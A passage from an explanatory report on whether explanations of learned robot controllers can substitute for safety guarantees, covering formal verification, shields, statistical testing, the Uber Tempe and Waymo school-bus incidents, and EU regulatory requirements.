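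Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, instead measure how each input affects the success of the whole task. They divide a successful run into phases and replace one kind of input during a phase, for instance by swapping the camera's view for an average image. Then they rerun the task from the start, with the robot responding to the situations its own actions create. They combine the results into importance scores using the same averaging as SHAP, with task success as the output. In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important input changed between phases, and the scores identified information critical to the task more faithfully than scores based on immediate actions.

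This is an improvement, but it explains only one successful run from one starting position. It is also slow, because the researchers sample 128 orders for each task. A task with three phases and four kinds of input would take more than 1,500 simulated runs.

### Too little time to use it

An engineer can wait for 1,500 runs, but the operator of the mobile robot has a little under half a second to press the stop button. When diagnosing a simulated car's crash, the method in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) typically took between 7 and 20 minutes to find a similar scene in which the car avoids crashing.

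Even instant explanations don't fully solve this, because people need time to think about them. To reduce overreliance on medical AI, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors wait 30 seconds before they see its recommendation. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 30 m in that time. The robot could stop while the operator thinks, but then someone has to show that it always stops safely, which is the original problem.

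### The case for post-hoc explanations

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she reasons that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because if an explanation were completely faithful, "one would not need the original model in the first place, only the explanation".

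Rudin's argument goes too far when applied to individual explanations. The explanation "It would have kept its speed if the person had been 1.6 m away" leaves out nearly everything about the controller, but it can still be true and useful to the operator. The argument is much stronger when an explanation has to support a safety claim. Such an explanation must be complete, because the behaviour it leaves out may include the part that kills someone.

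Interpretable controllers are a good solution where they work. Saulières lists 54 papers on policies that people can understand directly, such as rules, decision trees and equations. If the whole controller is a short rule, the coverage problem disappears, because an engineer can check the rule for every gap and speed. But a robot with a camera usually still needs a neural network to turn pixels into "person, 0.8 m". Readable models can also be less accurate than opaque ones.

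Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on more practical grounds. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency masks than with the AI's output alone. With the masks, the radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Doctors also trust colleagues whose stated reasons don't match how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false.

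This is a persuasive case for giving explanations to people who can check them, as a radiologist can by looking again at the highlighted spot on an X-ray. But the improvement is an average over many images, and an average can rise while some dangerous errors remain. Hatherley and his co-authors don't claim otherwise, and they recommend combining post-hoc explanations with information about reliability, training data and known weaknesses.

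Developers have an even better reason to use these maps, because they can help find faults. Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of background among the image regions that influence a robot's actions, and report that this share predicts how well the robot copes with new conditions. Researchers can also look for patterns across many maps, as *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for trained agents. If a map shows that wallpaper influences a robot's actions, a developer can test the robot in a room with different wallpaper, even if the map isn't right in every detail.

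### Diagnosing a crash

According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), when a robot driven by a vision-language-action model fails, engineers have no principled way to understand why beyond watching what it does. Yaacov and colleagues show how much an engineer can learn from behaviour alone if the failure can be replayed in a simulator. A neural controller steers their simulated car around obstacles. In one scene the car crashes into obstacle 6, and they replay the scene with some obstacles removed.

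| Obstacles left on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All of them | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, meaning a minimal set that reproduces the crash by itself. Obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are another. Obstacles 1 and 3 are a necessary explanation, a minimal set whose removal prevents the crash. An engineer who knew only the first sufficient explanation might move obstacle 3 and expect the car to get through, but obstacles 1, 5 and 6 would still cause the same crash.

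Trying every combination is impractical, since 19 obstacles have 524,288 possible subsets. The researchers' program first tries removing 50 random sets of obstacles, then scores each obstacle by the smallest set containing it that changed the outcome. Obstacles 1 and 3 would score a half each, because removing both is enough. The program then removes obstacles in order of score until the crash no longer happens, and puts back any it didn't need to remove. The search took between 52 and 2,305 simulated runs, depending on the track and the number of obstacles.

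The program always finds a necessary explanation, assuming that the car wouldn't crash on an empty track. This guarantee is far stronger than anything a heatmap offers, but it covers only one scene, one starting state and one simulator. It also covers only one particular crash, because the program counts the outcome as changed when the car no longer fails in the same way. The car might still hit obstacle 2 after obstacles 1 and 3 are removed.

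Explanations, including a diagnosis like this one, are therefore much better at refuting a safety claim than at supporting one. Suppose an engineer thinks the mobile robot is equally likely to have the 0.1 per cent fault or no fault. After 200 random states with reassuring explanations, the probability of the fault falls only from 50 to 45 per cent. A single state in which the robot drives at a person from too close raises it to 100 per cent.

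The explanation that leads the engineer to that state doesn't need to be faithful. If a misleading heatmap prompts an engineer to test the robot on a plain floor, and the robot runs into the test dummy, the collision still shows that the safety claim is false.

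## What does formal verification prove about a learned controller, and where does it stop?

A safety proof has to cover every permitted state, because a single collision is enough to refute the claim. Verification programs can do this by calculating with whole ranges of states instead of one state at a time. They work well for small controllers with a few inputs, but not yet for large networks that steer a robot from camera images. For those networks, engineers can add a separate safety check or estimate the failure rate from tests.

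### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a very small network sets the mobile robot's speed from the distance *d* to the person ahead, in metres:

speed = ReLU(2*d* − 1) − ReLU(*d* − 0.8) m/s.

ReLU is a standard neural network function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.1 m/s while the person is between 1.0 and 1.2 m away.

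Bound propagation bounds the network's output over the whole input range at once. Here ReLU(2*d* − 1) lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and ReLU(*d* − 0.8) lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so the speed can't exceed 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 m/s. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.1 m/s.

The bound is too high because the value 1.4 occurs only at 1.2 m and the value 0.2 only at 1.0 m, and the person can't be at both distances at once. Splitting the range at 1.1 m reduces the error.

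| Distance (m) | ReLU(2*d* − 1) | ReLU(*d* − 0.8) | Highest possible speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.1 |

Neither half allows more than 1.1 m/s, so the limit holds over the whole range. A verification program automates this process, splitting the pieces it can't decide until it has proved the property everywhere, found an input that breaks it, or run out of time.

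Linear bound propagation needs fewer splits because it keeps *d* in the formula. Both terms are positive throughout this range, so the speed is exactly (2*d* − 1) − (*d* − 0.8) = *d* − 0.2, which is at most 1.0 m/s. If the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, the program bounds the ReLU above and below with straight lines, which makes the final bounds looser but still correct. For example, if the input *x* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2.

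Kwiatkowska (2025) explains in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* that calculating the exact range is usually impractical for larger networks. Most programs therefore compute bounds instead, so a failed proof may mean only that the bounds were too loose, as with the 1.2 m/s above.

### From one command to a whole drive

The proof covers a single command. A controller that commanded 1 m/s at every distance would pass the same check and drive into the person. Even the controller in the example may move the robot to a distance outside the range that the proof covers.

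Reachability analysis calculates every state the robot could reach as the closed loop runs. Suppose the controller updates ten times a second and the robot takes on each new speed at once. Splitting the range as before gives a speed between 0.7 and 1.1 m/s, so after 0.1 seconds the person is between 0.89 and 1.13 m away. The program feeds this range into the network to calculate the next one, then repeats the process. If none of the ranges includes an unsafe distance, the robot is safe for every step the program has calculated.

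The true range after one step is 0.92 to 1.10 m, which is narrower than the starting range because the robot drives faster when the person is farther away. The calculated range is wider than the starting range because the program loses this connection between distance and speed. The errors can build up quickly, and after many steps the calculated range may include a collision that could never happen. Manganaris and colleagues describe how later tools reduced this problem by approximating the network with a polynomial, which preserves some of the connection between the network's input and output.

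Reachability analysis can also run backwards, starting from a collision and finding every state that could lead to one. For the mobile robot moving at 1.8 m/s, these include every state with a gap below 1.17 m, even if it brakes as hard as it can. One version, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats the problem as a game against the worst possible disturbance, such as a person who always walks towards the robot. The traditional method uses a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

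### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can cover an unlimited number of steps with one proof. It is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

- *B* is zero or more in every permitted starting state.
- *B* is negative in every unsafe state.
- *B* never becomes negative while the controller runs from a permitted starting state.

The robot can't reach an unsafe state without *B* becoming negative on the way, so the three conditions together prove that it stays safe.

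Suppose that any distance below 0.5 m is unsafe and the robot always starts at least that far away. Then *B* = *d* − 0.5 meets the first two conditions. To check the third, engineers can use a condition from Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*:

rate of change of *B* + α(*B*) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In other words, *B* may fall quickly when it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero. With α(*B*) = 2*B*, the condition for the robot becomes

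speed ≤ 2(*d* − 0.5).

Between 0.5 and 0.8 m, the example controller's speed is 2*d* − 1, which equals this limit. Beyond 0.8 m, its speed is *d* − 0.2, which is below the limit. The condition therefore holds at every permitted distance, and the robot never comes closer than 0.5 m, however long it drives.

Most robots are too complicated for anyone to guess a suitable *B*, so engineers often train a second neural network to act as *B*. Training checks the conditions only at sample states, as Manganaris and colleagues point out, so a verification program has to check them everywhere else. If the program finds a state that breaks a condition, engineers can add that state to the training data and retrain the network.

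Vertovec and colleagues verify a related function called a control barrier function. It requires only that each state have some available action that satisfies the condition, so verifying it proves that the robot can stay safe, but not that its learned controller will choose the safe actions. Their program divides the states into triangles, or their equivalents for more variables, and splits a shape along its longest edge when the bounds are inconclusive.

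The largest verified network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, or roughly 66,000 weights, and verifying it took 145 seconds and about 9,000 regions. Verifying a much smaller network, with two layers of 64 units, took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. Most of the splitting happens where *B* or the condition is close to zero, because even slightly loose bounds there leave the answer undecided.

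### Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov functions prove stability, meaning that the robot settles at a target state. A Lyapunov function *V* is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it keeps decreasing until the robot arrives. If the target is to stand still 0.5 m from the person, *V* = (*d* − 0.5)² works for the example controller, because the robot keeps approaching whenever it is more than 0.5 m away.

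Stability doesn't guarantee safety, so an engineer who wants both has to prove them separately. For example, a robot that lurched from 1.0 m to 0.1 m away from the person in one step would still satisfy the requirement that *V* decreases, because *V* would fall from 0.25 to 0.16.

Stability proofs also apply only to starting states within a certain region, which may be smaller than the region where the controller works. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a verified neural controller uses a magnet to hold an iron ball at a chosen height. Calculations indicate that it would succeed from more starting states than the proof covers.

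### From aircraft advice to camera images

The standard test case for verifying neural networks is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that give aircraft turn advice to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation, scores five possible advisories, and gives the one with the lowest score. Engineers wrote ten properties that restrict the scores in particular situations. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks.

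These checks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2026, three programs could complete all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The programs proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

Each check covers only one piece of advice. To show that two aircraft won't collide, an engineer must also model how they move and how the advice changes during the encounter.

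The competition takes place every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in the previous round, and the 2026 results list 13 programs. The table shows how the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the tests most relevant to robots.

| What the engineers checked | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
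|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a quadrotor drone | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing with generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition as the camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photo classification with altered pixels | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

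Each check on the very large networks in the last row tests only whether limited changes to the pixels of one photograph could alter the label. Such checks are useful because small changes can cause serious errors. Kwiatkowska gives an example of a network that classified a red traffic light as green after one pixel changed. But the checks cover only a tiny part of what a camera could record, so they don't show that verification works for very large networks in general.

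The object-recognition test typically allows the camera to move a hundredth of a millimetre or turn 0.00025 degrees. A robot controller described in the second section succeeded only 22 per cent of the time after its camera turned 13 degrees, tens of thousands of times as far.

The quadrotor and safety-certificate tests do concern closed loops. Their networks have at most 4,000 weights and six inputs.

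Recent papers on neural controllers report proofs on a similar scale. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) gives full stability proofs for systems with two variables and for a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables. For three systems with six variables, the researchers mostly had to rely on a search that found no counterexamples.

They also trained a controller for a drone with 12 variables. In simulation, more than a million sampled flights all settled at the target, but longer searches often found states that broke the conditions for the stability proof. Both findings can be true because a drone can reach its target even if the function chosen for the proof doesn't decrease at every moment. Without a valid function, though, the simulated flights don't prove that the controller is stable.

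Papers from 2026 report the same difficulty. The magnet and iron ball system has three variables, and *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves systems with more variables to future work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) explains that interval bounds are often uninformative over large ranges, while more exact solvers scale poorly to larger problems.

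### Why vision-language-action models are out of reach

Vision-language-action models often have billions of weights and usually contain transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because they multiply their internal values. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties of image-classifying transformers with at most 76,000 weights. Each property allowed the pixels to change by at most 1/255 of their range. A robot model with 4 billion weights is more than 50,000 times as large.

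Manganaris and colleagues found that many verification tools handle only fairly shallow networks of simple types. They also report that forward reachability methods have succeeded mostly in small simulations, such as simplified cars and quadrotors. These methods need an accurate mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings.

That requirement would be a problem even if verification programs became much faster. Five numbers describe the whole situation for ACAS Xu, but to prove that a household robot never scalds anyone, engineers would need a model of how people move around a kitchen, how liquids spill, and what the camera records in each case. They would also have to define "never scalds anyone" precisely in terms of that model's variables.

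### What a proof takes for granted

The proof that the mobile robot never comes within 0.5 m of a person can be mathematically correct and still fail to protect them, because it depends on the safety property, the model of the robot and its surroundings, the sensing, and the network's exact weights.

**The safety property.** In the example, *d* is the distance from the robot's sensor to the person. If the robot is carrying a board that sticks out 0.6 m in front of the sensor, the board can hit someone while the sensor is still more than 0.5 m away. The property still holds, but it is the wrong one because it doesn't account for the board.

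In the model used for the proof, the robot reaches each new speed instantly. If commands take effect 0.2 seconds late and the controller updates ten times a second, a robot that starts 1 m away at 0.8 m/s will stop about 0.49 m from the person, a centimetre inside the region that the proof ruled out. The model can also be wrong in less obvious ways. In the competition's quadrotor test, a small neural network approximates a standard set of equations for the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to this approximation.

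The proof assumes accurate sensing. If the sensor overestimates every distance by 0.3 m, a robot that should stop 0.5 m from a person stops 0.2 m away. Cameras are a harder problem because nobody can easily describe every image that might show a person 1 m away. In the aircraft-taxiing test, engineers used a second network to generate a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for the surroundings. This reduces thousands of pixels to four inputs, but the proof covers only images that this network can generate, which may not include a runway with a long shadow across it.

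**The proofs hold only for the exact weights that were verified.** If retraining changes the 2 in the robot's formula to 2.1, the speed at 1.2 m becomes 1.12 m/s, which breaks the limit of 1.1 m/s, and the robot still moves at 5 cm/s when it is 0.5 m from the person. A 5 per cent change in one weight therefore invalidates both proofs, so engineers need to verify the network again after every update.

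Rounding can invalidate a safety proof even when nobody changes the weights. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the robot's computer rounds every result. If a controller's top speed were exactly at the 1.1 m/s limit, a tiny rounding error could take it over. Ladner and colleagues encountered this problem when they checked counterexamples, because different software can calculate slightly different outputs from the same network. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

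Verification programs can also have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One of them, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after a sampling-based search, which its developer acknowledges isn't a sound proof. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want every program to output a proof that other software can check, so users don't have to trust the program that found it.

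### Putting a shield around the controller

An engineer who can't verify a learned controller can still verify a shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. For example, when the controller outputs a speed, the shield checks it against a rule before the robot acts on it.

Suppose the shield checks the mobile robot ten times a second. It permits a speed *v* only if the robot could drive at that speed until the next check and then still stop in time:

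0.1*v* + 0.2*v* + *v*²/4 ≤ *d*.

If the controller proposes 1.8 m/s with a person 1.0 m ahead, as the faulty controller in the previous section did, the left-hand side is 1.35 m, so the shield rejects the command and brakes. The highest speed it permits at that distance is about 1.48 m/s.

Braking is always still possible because the shield ensured this at the previous check. This argument relies only on the shield's rule and a sound model of the robot's motion and surroundings, so it holds for any learned controller, regardless of size.

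A shield also needs a fallback action that is safe when every other option has failed. A wheeled robot can brake, but a drone that cuts its motors falls out of the air, and a surgical robot that freezes with an instrument inside a patient may cause harm. Engineers therefore have to find and verify a fallback for each type of robot. A control barrier function can help, because it guarantees that a safe action exists in every state it covers. The shield can then choose the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed.

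A strict shield that has to assume every pedestrian could suddenly walk towards the robot at top speed may permit so little movement in a crowd that the robot is useless. Kwiatkowska describes a shield that instead predicts where pedestrians will go and adds a safety margin based on how accurate its predictions have been. If 95 per cent of recent predictions were within 0.4 m of the person's real position, for example, the shield might keep the robot at least 0.4 m from each predicted position. The robot can move more freely, but the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

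Shields also depend on their sensors. If the shield and the controller use the same camera network to find people, both fail when that network misses someone. A separate laser scanner makes this less likely, though it might still miss a glass door. The mobile robot's shield also enforces only its stopping rule, so it would not prevent the robot from running over someone's belongings.

The backup system described in the fourth section, which braked for the cyclist, did a similar job to a shield, and it also hid the planner's fault from the safety driver. An operator who only sees the robot always stop in time can't tell how often the shield intervened. Engineers should at least record every intervention, because a rising number may be a sign that the controller has got worse.

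Run-time monitoring requires less than a full shield. A monitor checks for broken rules or unusual situations while the robot works, and can stop the robot so a person can take over. Manganaris and colleagues report that monitors have worked on real robots with one or two arms. Many of these monitors detect behaviour unlike the training data or ask a large vision-language model whether something looks wrong, so they can miss failures. If a monitor only alerts the operator, the operator must also react in time.

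### Counting test runs without a failure

Engineers can also run the robot many times and calculate how often it could plausibly fail. If the probability of failure in each run is *p*, the probability of completing *n* independent runs without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1 per cent and *n* is 3,000, the robot has about a 5 per cent chance of passing every run. A higher failure rate would make that chance smaller. Engineers who see no failures in 3,000 runs can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent per run. For other large numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

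A robot that makes 100 trips a day with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent fails about once every ten days, which may be acceptable for dropped parcels but not for collisions with people. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run lasts a minute, one robot would need almost six years of continuous testing.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If all 3,000 runs took place in bright light, they support no conclusion about dim light. The runs also have to be independent, so 3,000 trips past the same dummy in the same aisle provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent runs would.

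Engineers must count the failures too. After one failure, they would need about 4,700 runs in total to support the same limit of 0.1 per cent. If they retrain the controller to fix the fault, its weights change, so they should restart the count.

A partial proof can sometimes supplement these tests. Kwiatkowska describes methods that calculate what proportion of a network's inputs satisfy a property when the property doesn't hold for all of them. If the speed limit in the first example were 0.95 m/s, the controller would obey it at distances up to 1.15 m, which is 75 per cent of the range. The chance of obeying the limit also depends on where people stand, and would be below 75 per cent if they were usually between 1.15 and 1.2 m away.

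Simulation makes large numbers of runs practical. If the million flights of the 12-variable drone were independent, they support a failure rate below about three in a million for starting states chosen in the same way. But all of them were simulated, so the figure doesn't apply to a real drone in gusty wind.

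## When are explanations used in place of safety guarantees?

Nobody can yet prove that a large controller steering from camera images is safe, and testing one thoroughly can take years. Companies that want to use robots with such controllers anyway often have a person watch them, and offer explanations to help that person, or a regulator, trust the robot. The person and the explanation then take the place of a proof or a shield. Whether this is reasonable depends on the claim made about the robot, the conditions in which it must hold, and what would show it to be false.

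### A safety driver as the fallback

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

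| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looks at the road |
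| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber included the one-second pause because false alarms were common and it wanted to give the operator time to take over if the danger was real. If the car still couldn't avoid a crash after the pause, it was designed not to brake hard just to soften the impact. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking immediately at the software's limit of 0.71 g, about 7 m/s², would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. In simulations by the manufacturer,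 Volvo, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed ideal sensors.

Uber was therefore relying on its operators, at every moment of every shift, to notice any emergency the software couldn't handle and take over in time. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, which would probably have been enough. But this operator was streaming a video on her phone, and she had spent 34 per cent of her driving time looking down.

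Uber could have discovered this problem earlier, because its cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor.

They also concluded from earlier research that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Making a controller more reliable therefore makes its operator less likely to catch the remaining failures. This is a problem when the operator is the fallback, as on this route, which Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times.

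A better explanation of the controller would probably not have saved the woman. The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor. A display that switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" might have alarmed an operator who was looking at it, but the operator could have seen the woman by watching the road.

New displays can make supervision worse if companies use them to justify cutting staff. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one, after fitting a tablet that made it easier to record events. The tablet didn't explain the car's decisions, but a company could use an explanation display to justify the same cut. When testing resumed, Uber put two operators back in each car, added a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

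Companies that rely on an operator to step in can test whether the operator does so, for instance by staging failures without warning on a closed track. An operator who caught all 20 of 20 staged failures could still plausibly miss up to 14 per cent of such failures, and real failures would be much rarer, so it would be harder to stay alert for them.

### A remote agent who gave the wrong answer

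In a more recent case, the car stopped and sent a person a question, so inattention doesn't seem to have been the obvious problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. Nobody was hurt.

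The software's question was a good explanation by most standards. It was short and correctly identified what the car was unsure about, and the car was stationary, so the agent didn't have to react within half a second. The agent still answered incorrectly, and the investigators have not yet determined why. The remedy depends on the cause, since a poor video image would call for a better camera or connection, while pressure to answer quickly would call for more agents.

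Waymo's arrangement differs from Uber's because the car is meant to handle emergencies without a person, and the agent only gives advice. The claim is that a remote agent can reliably resolve the car's uncertainty. One wrong answer shows that agents can err, but their error rate is more informative. In a hypothetical example, if cars ask 1,000 such questions about school buses a year and agents wrongly answer "No" to one in 100, cars will pass ten school buses illegally.

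Waymo could reduce that number without better explanations. If the car has stopped and its software detects a possible school bus, a fixed rule could keep the car stationary until the bus moves off or a second agent confirms the answer. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind an ordinary bus. The rule would work like a shield, but it would still depend on the software detecting a possible school bus.

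The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that school officials in Austin have counted at least 19 incidents in which Waymo cars broke the law around school buses. It also reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about the industry's use of remote operators. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update a month before the January incident.

### What European rules require

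The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems and information for the people who oversee them. Article 13 requires the systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

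It is much easier for an inspector to check that a robot has a stop button and a manual than to check that human oversight is effective. Uber's car is an example of the problem, although the Act leaves cars to their own approval rules. Its operator could have braked at any moment but didn't. To find out whether a factory robot's operator would do better, an inspector would have to watch operators at work or stage failures.

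The two articles apply alongside Article 9, which requires risk management, including testing, and Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A manufacturer can't satisfy Articles 9 and 15 by providing a good explanation.

Most robot makers have some time to prepare. The requirements for many high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) explains that the requirements were postponed because they were about to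 take effect before the technical standards that support them were finished.

Legislators also argued over whether the Act should cover industrial products. The European Parliament wanted to exempt machinery, toys and similar products because other safety laws already cover them. The final regulation amends the EU's Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act, so some of robot makers' duties may fall under machinery law instead.

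The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, comes closest to requiring explanations from robots. Under its ergonomics requirements, manufacturers must, where relevant, design machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to tell operators what they are going to do and why. A separate requirement on the safety of control systems prohibits these machines from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. A robot that clearly announced it was about to leave its permitted area would meet the first requirement but break the second.

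The regulation also requires manufacturers to first remove a hazard through design if they can, then add protective measures such as guards, and only then inform users about the remaining risks. An explanation for the operator belongs to the last step, so a manufacturer who could fit a shield shouldn't rely on an explanation instead.

The industrial robot standard ISO 10218:2025 requires a risk assessment and sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as a protective stop. A common requirement is performance level d, which under the related standard ISO 13849 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, or less than one in 250 years for a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year. Engineers can show that a simple stop circuit is this reliable from the known failure rates of its parts, but they have no comparable method for a large neural network. This is a good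 reason to give the safety function to a separate component.

A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes one kind of explanation for developers, certifiers and accident investigators, and another for end users such as pilots, who need relevant information at a time when they can use it. The paper has separate objectives for checking the training data and verifying the trained model.

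None of these texts treats an explanation as a substitute for evidence that the system is safe. They generally don't require a mathematical proof, so manufacturers can also use testing and established engineering methods.

### Giving confidence to a certifier

Certifiers might still want explanations as part of that evidence. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) examine this possibility in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, on behalf of a working group of mainly French companies and research institutes, including Airbus, Renault and the railway operator SNCF. They say explanations could "give confidence to the authority". A precise and correct explanation of a model's behaviour could allow the certifier to assess the system with a proper understanding of its design.

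They then caution that nobody can guarantee such an explanation exists for a given model, and that there were no concrete methods for showing that an explanation was correct. They also note that a complete causal account of a neural network might be good enough to replace the network, which is close to Rudin's argument in the fifth section.

A certifier's confidence is also a strange goal, because it can rise without the system getting any safer. If an explanation could be wrong without weakening any specific claim about the system, it affects the certifier's trust but isn't evidence of safety. An explanation can support a specific claim, such as that the network doesn't use the runway's paint colour to judge its position, and a test with differently coloured paint can refute that claim.

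Delseny and colleagues think that the need for explanations depends on what the human has to do:

- **Full autonomy.** No operator can step in, so the system needs strong guarantees across a very wide range of circumstances. Explanations are mainly useful after an accident, to find the cause and work out how far the fault extends.
- **Handover on request.** The operator has to know what is happening, why the system is handing over, what it failed to solve, and which actions are available. Understanding the network's internal logic is unnecessary and may slow the operator down.
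- **Constant supervision.** The operator has to see at once what the system has decided and which object it is reacting to, perhaps through markings overlaid on the view of the road. A doctor who reviews an AI diagnosis has more time and needs fuller reasons.

This is sensible advice about what to show operators, but only the first case mentions guarantees about the system itself. Handover and supervision also need evidence that the operator will respond in time. The Tempe crash shows what can happen when a company assumes the operator will.

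The working group lists explainability as one of seven challenges for certification, alongside robustness and verifiability, but does not settle how much explainability certification needs. The paper covers only models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. This includes many controllers trained by imitation but not those trained by reinforcement learning.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives explanations a narrower and more convincing role, which is to help engineers find faults before a system enters service. Networks often learn accidental patterns from their training data. One that was supposed to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for bears. An explanation that highlights the snow lets an engineer discover this. The engineer can also test the suspicion directly by editing the background and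 seeing whether the answer changes.

An explanation that highlights the animal is less informative, because it only supports the claim that the network ignored the snow in that image. The network might still use snow in others. The report recommends better test data and better explanation methods for finding such patterns.

It concludes that engineers have to rely on testing because formal methods don't scale to large networks, and it doesn't suggest that explanations could substitute for formal verification. It also warns that some assumptions behind those tests, such as that the training data varies in all the ways that matter, are impossible to check before deployment. Overall, it finds that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training tends to sacrifice accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones.

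### Claims that a robot is safe because it is explainable

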